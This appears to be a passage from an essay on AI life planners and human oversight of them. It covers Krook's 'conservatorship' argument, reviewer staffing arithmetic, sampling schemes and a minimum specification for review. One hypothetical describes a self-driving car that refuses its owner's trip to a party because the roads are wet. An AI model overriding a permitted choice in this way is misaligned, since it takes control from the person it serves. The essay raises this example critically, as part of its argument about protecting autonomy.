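Krook's argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that people have free will and that nothing can compensate them for losing their autonomy. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at many tasks. The third is that people will hand over more and more decisions, until choosing for oneself just means choosing worse. The fourth is that institutions will then come to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones. People would then have worse lives if they insisted on deciding for themselves than if they submitted.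 Krook compares this with a conservatorship over humanity "for our own good".

In one of his examples, a self-driving car refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet, and its assessment of the roads may well be correct.

Krook's main analogy is the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears. From 2008 to 2021, it gave her father control over her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to go on world tours. In his view, her case shows how disempowering it is when someone else makes all your decisions, even in your own interest.

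Spears told the court that she wanted her life back, and many of her fans doubted that the arrangement was for her benefit, so her case is better evidence about control that may have harmed someone than about control that helps. Krook's first assumption is also too strong for small losses of control, because most people would gladly give up some control over their brakes to avoid a crash.

A more basic objection is that a person who can refuse the machine's advice isn't under a conservatorship. Krook's best answer is his fourth assumption. If employers and insurers began to treat people who plan their own lives as reckless, the nurse could still refuse a planner, but she might lose a job or affordable insurance as a result.

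Checking individual plans would never reveal this problem, because every plan might be excellent. An institution would have to protect people's ability to leave, and it could borrow two rules from guardianship law. A court can end a guardianship, as one ended Spears's in November 2021. By analogy, the nurse should be able to stop using the planner without losing her benefit or her records. Before appointing a guardian, courts must also consider less restrictive help, such as supported decision-making, in which the adult makes decisions with help from people they trust. Similarly, a planner shouldn't act where advice would be enough.

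### How many reviewers it would take

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a planner has one million users, and each gets two major plans a year. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each plan, reviewing them all takes 1,000,000 hours a year. At 1,600 hours a year per reviewer, the institution would need 625 reviewers.

This assumes that reviewers only read. If one plan in ten needs another hour for phone calls and written reasons, the institution needs 750 reviewers. Having two independent reviewers for every plan would roughly double the figure.

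Reviewing only 2% of the plans would take 12 or 13 people, or 15 with the extra hours. That costs less, but it directly protects very few users. If 5% of the two million plans are defective, or 100,000, a random 2% sample would include about 2,000 of them. Reviewers who caught 40% of those would stop 800 defective plans, and the other 99,200 would go through.

The small team can still do a lot of good if the provider has to correct what they find. Suppose 20,000 of the defective plans contain the same false pension rule. About 400 of these would be in the random 2% over the year, and the reviewers would recognise about 160. After the first few, they could make the provider correct the rule for everyone and search for the plans that had already used it. So a 2% review is mainly a way to inspect the system, and it would be misleading to tell the nurse that a human checks her plan.

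### Choosing the 2%

Choosing plans for review purely at random gives the least biased estimate of how often the system goes wrong. But reviewers then spend most of their time on ordinary plans, while a plan that empties someone's savings has only a 2% chance of being reviewed.

Courts face the same problem with guardians. NCSC's *Monitoring Guardianships* suggests managing each case according to its needs instead of treating all cases alike in the order they arrive. NCSC's *proactive monitoring* recommends listing guardians whose reports are missing and monitoring cases with worrying features more closely. The warning signs in NCSC's *Adopting a guardianship review protocol* include unauthorised transfers and guardians who mix their own money with that of the person under guardianship.

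Signs that a plan needs human review might be a resignation, a large transfer, a gap in the log, a conflict with something the user said earlier, or a recommendation that earns the company a commission. Low confidence reported by the planner is another sign, but a weak one. A planner that has learned a false pension rule may report complete confidence in it, so reviewers who looked only at low-confidence plans would miss the error.

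It therefore makes sense to divide the 40,000 reviews among, for example, 10,000 plans chosen at random, 20,000 chosen for their warning signs, and 10,000 whose users ask for a review. The random group would still contain about 100 copies of the false pension rule. Requests would bring in problems that no warning sign covers, but they couldn't replace the other two groups, because users who don't suspect a problem won't ask.

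The EDPS warns that sampling normally catches harm too late, because reviewers look at decisions that have already taken effect. To avoid this, the planner could hold each selected plan until the review is over, with a deadline so that the user doesn't lose a job offer while waiting. The EDPS also wants the sample to represent different groups of people. If only 1% of users are nurses, the random group will include about 100 of their plans, which may be too few to reveal a problem that affects only nurses. The institution could deliberately add more nurses' plans to the sample.

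The provider must not choose which plans the institution reviews. It also shouldn't know the exact thresholds for review, or it could split a £6,000 transfer into three to stay under a £5,000 limit. The institution can publish the kinds of plans it looks for and what it finds without announcing which ones it will review next.

### Four objections

#### Cost

Suppose each reviewer costs £60,000 a year, including office space and a share of managers' salaries. Reading every plan would cost £37.5 million, or £37.50 per user, while reading 2% would cost £750,000, or 75p per user. Many people might pay £37.50 to avoid a ruined pension, but a poorer user might choose a cheaper planner with no reviewers.

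The institution can check a sample closely instead of reading everything, use software for facts that software can check, and reserve full human review for the most dangerous steps. A levy on every provider would stop companies from competing by cutting reviewers. Oversight still wouldn't be free, and Minnesota shows the risk of a state creating duties without enough people to carry them out.

#### Intimate data in a stranger's hands

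To judge the nurse's plan, a reviewer may have to read about her debts, her sleep, her mother's falls and whether she wants children. She might reasonably prefer a mistake in the plan to having all this read by a stranger or, in a small town, by someone she knows.

Reviewers can do much of the checking without her whole story. Someone who checks the pension pause needs the scheme's rules and her record of contributions, but not her name. The institution could show reviewers only what each check requires, and let her see who opened her file and why. But nobody can judge whether she should move away from her mother without knowing about her mother. A private user should have to agree before that kind of review. The sample will then leave out people who refuse, and they may differ from those who accept, so the institution should disclose this when it publishes its results.

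#### Capture by the provider

Reviewers can gradually come to serve the company they are supposed to check, even if nobody bribes them. An auditor wants the contract renewed. A reviewer may hope for a better-paid job at the company, and she depends on its engineers to explain how the planner works.

An independent body could collect the levy and assign reviewers, so that no provider chooses its own. It could also rotate reviewers, ban them from working for a provider for a year or two after they leave, and publish their findings. Reviewers would still depend on the provider's engineers for explanations, so the body would need a few technical staff who can tell when an explanation is nonsense, and it would have to pay them enough to stay.

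#### Paternalism

The nurse may not want an institution inspecting her plans. She is an adult and doesn't need official approval to take a friend's advice.

The institution would restrain the provider and would have no right to overrule a competent adult. A private user should be able to decline a review of her own plan, but the company should not be able to refuse inspection of its system.

A person who bought a planner to save effort will be annoyed when the institution holds her plan for two days. The institution should measure how often it delays sound plans and treat those delays as a real drawback.

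The objection is much weaker when an employment office imposes the planner, because the institution then protects the nurse from someone else's control over her life.

### A minimum specification

A working check would need at least the following seven things. Some have evidence behind them, but nobody has tested the whole set on life planners.

1. Independence. Neither the provider nor the office that benefits from quick approvals should appoint, pay or promote the reviewer. There is some evidence for this, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. It doesn't prove that outside reviewers catch more errors, so the rest of the case is argument.

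2. Access. The reviewer should see the plan, the facts and rules behind it, the main options the system rejected and any payment the provider stands to receive. This rests mostly on argument, though extra information may have helped the child welfare staff in Allegheny County to catch errors.

3. Power to suspend. The reviewer should be able to hold a plan for a short, fixed time, and the institution should be able to stop the provider from using a faulty feature on everyone. This follows from what a check is for, because someone who can't stop or change anything can't prevent harm. Ofqual's advisers are an example. How long a hold should last is a matter of judgement.

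4. A caseload limit. At 30 minutes a plan, a seven-hour day allows 14 plans with no breaks or phone calls, so the limit should be lower. The record of the Polish employment offices fits the case for a limit, but their advisers were under other pressures too. No study gives the right number for life plans, and the half-hour is invented.

5. Reasons in writing. The reviewer should briefly record why a plan passed as well as why one did not. If only objections need reasons, approving becomes the easier choice. This is an argument, and Green lists written justification for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

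6. Appeal. The planned person should be able to take the decision to someone who had no part in it, with a deadline for the answer. The right itself rests on an argument about fairness. The need to staff it properly rests on evidence, because Minnesota had a complaints process and still couldn't investigate recent complaints on time.

7. Published tests of the reviewers. The institution should regularly plant errors among the plans and publish how many its reviewers catch and how many sound plans they block. The need for testing has the best evidence of the seven, since experiments have repeatedly found that qualified people miss errors. That publishing the results would improve matters is an argument. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, so the institution should publish figures for whole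 teams and use individual results only for training, rest or a lighter caseload. If a team keeps failing, the institution should stop telling people that a human check protects them.
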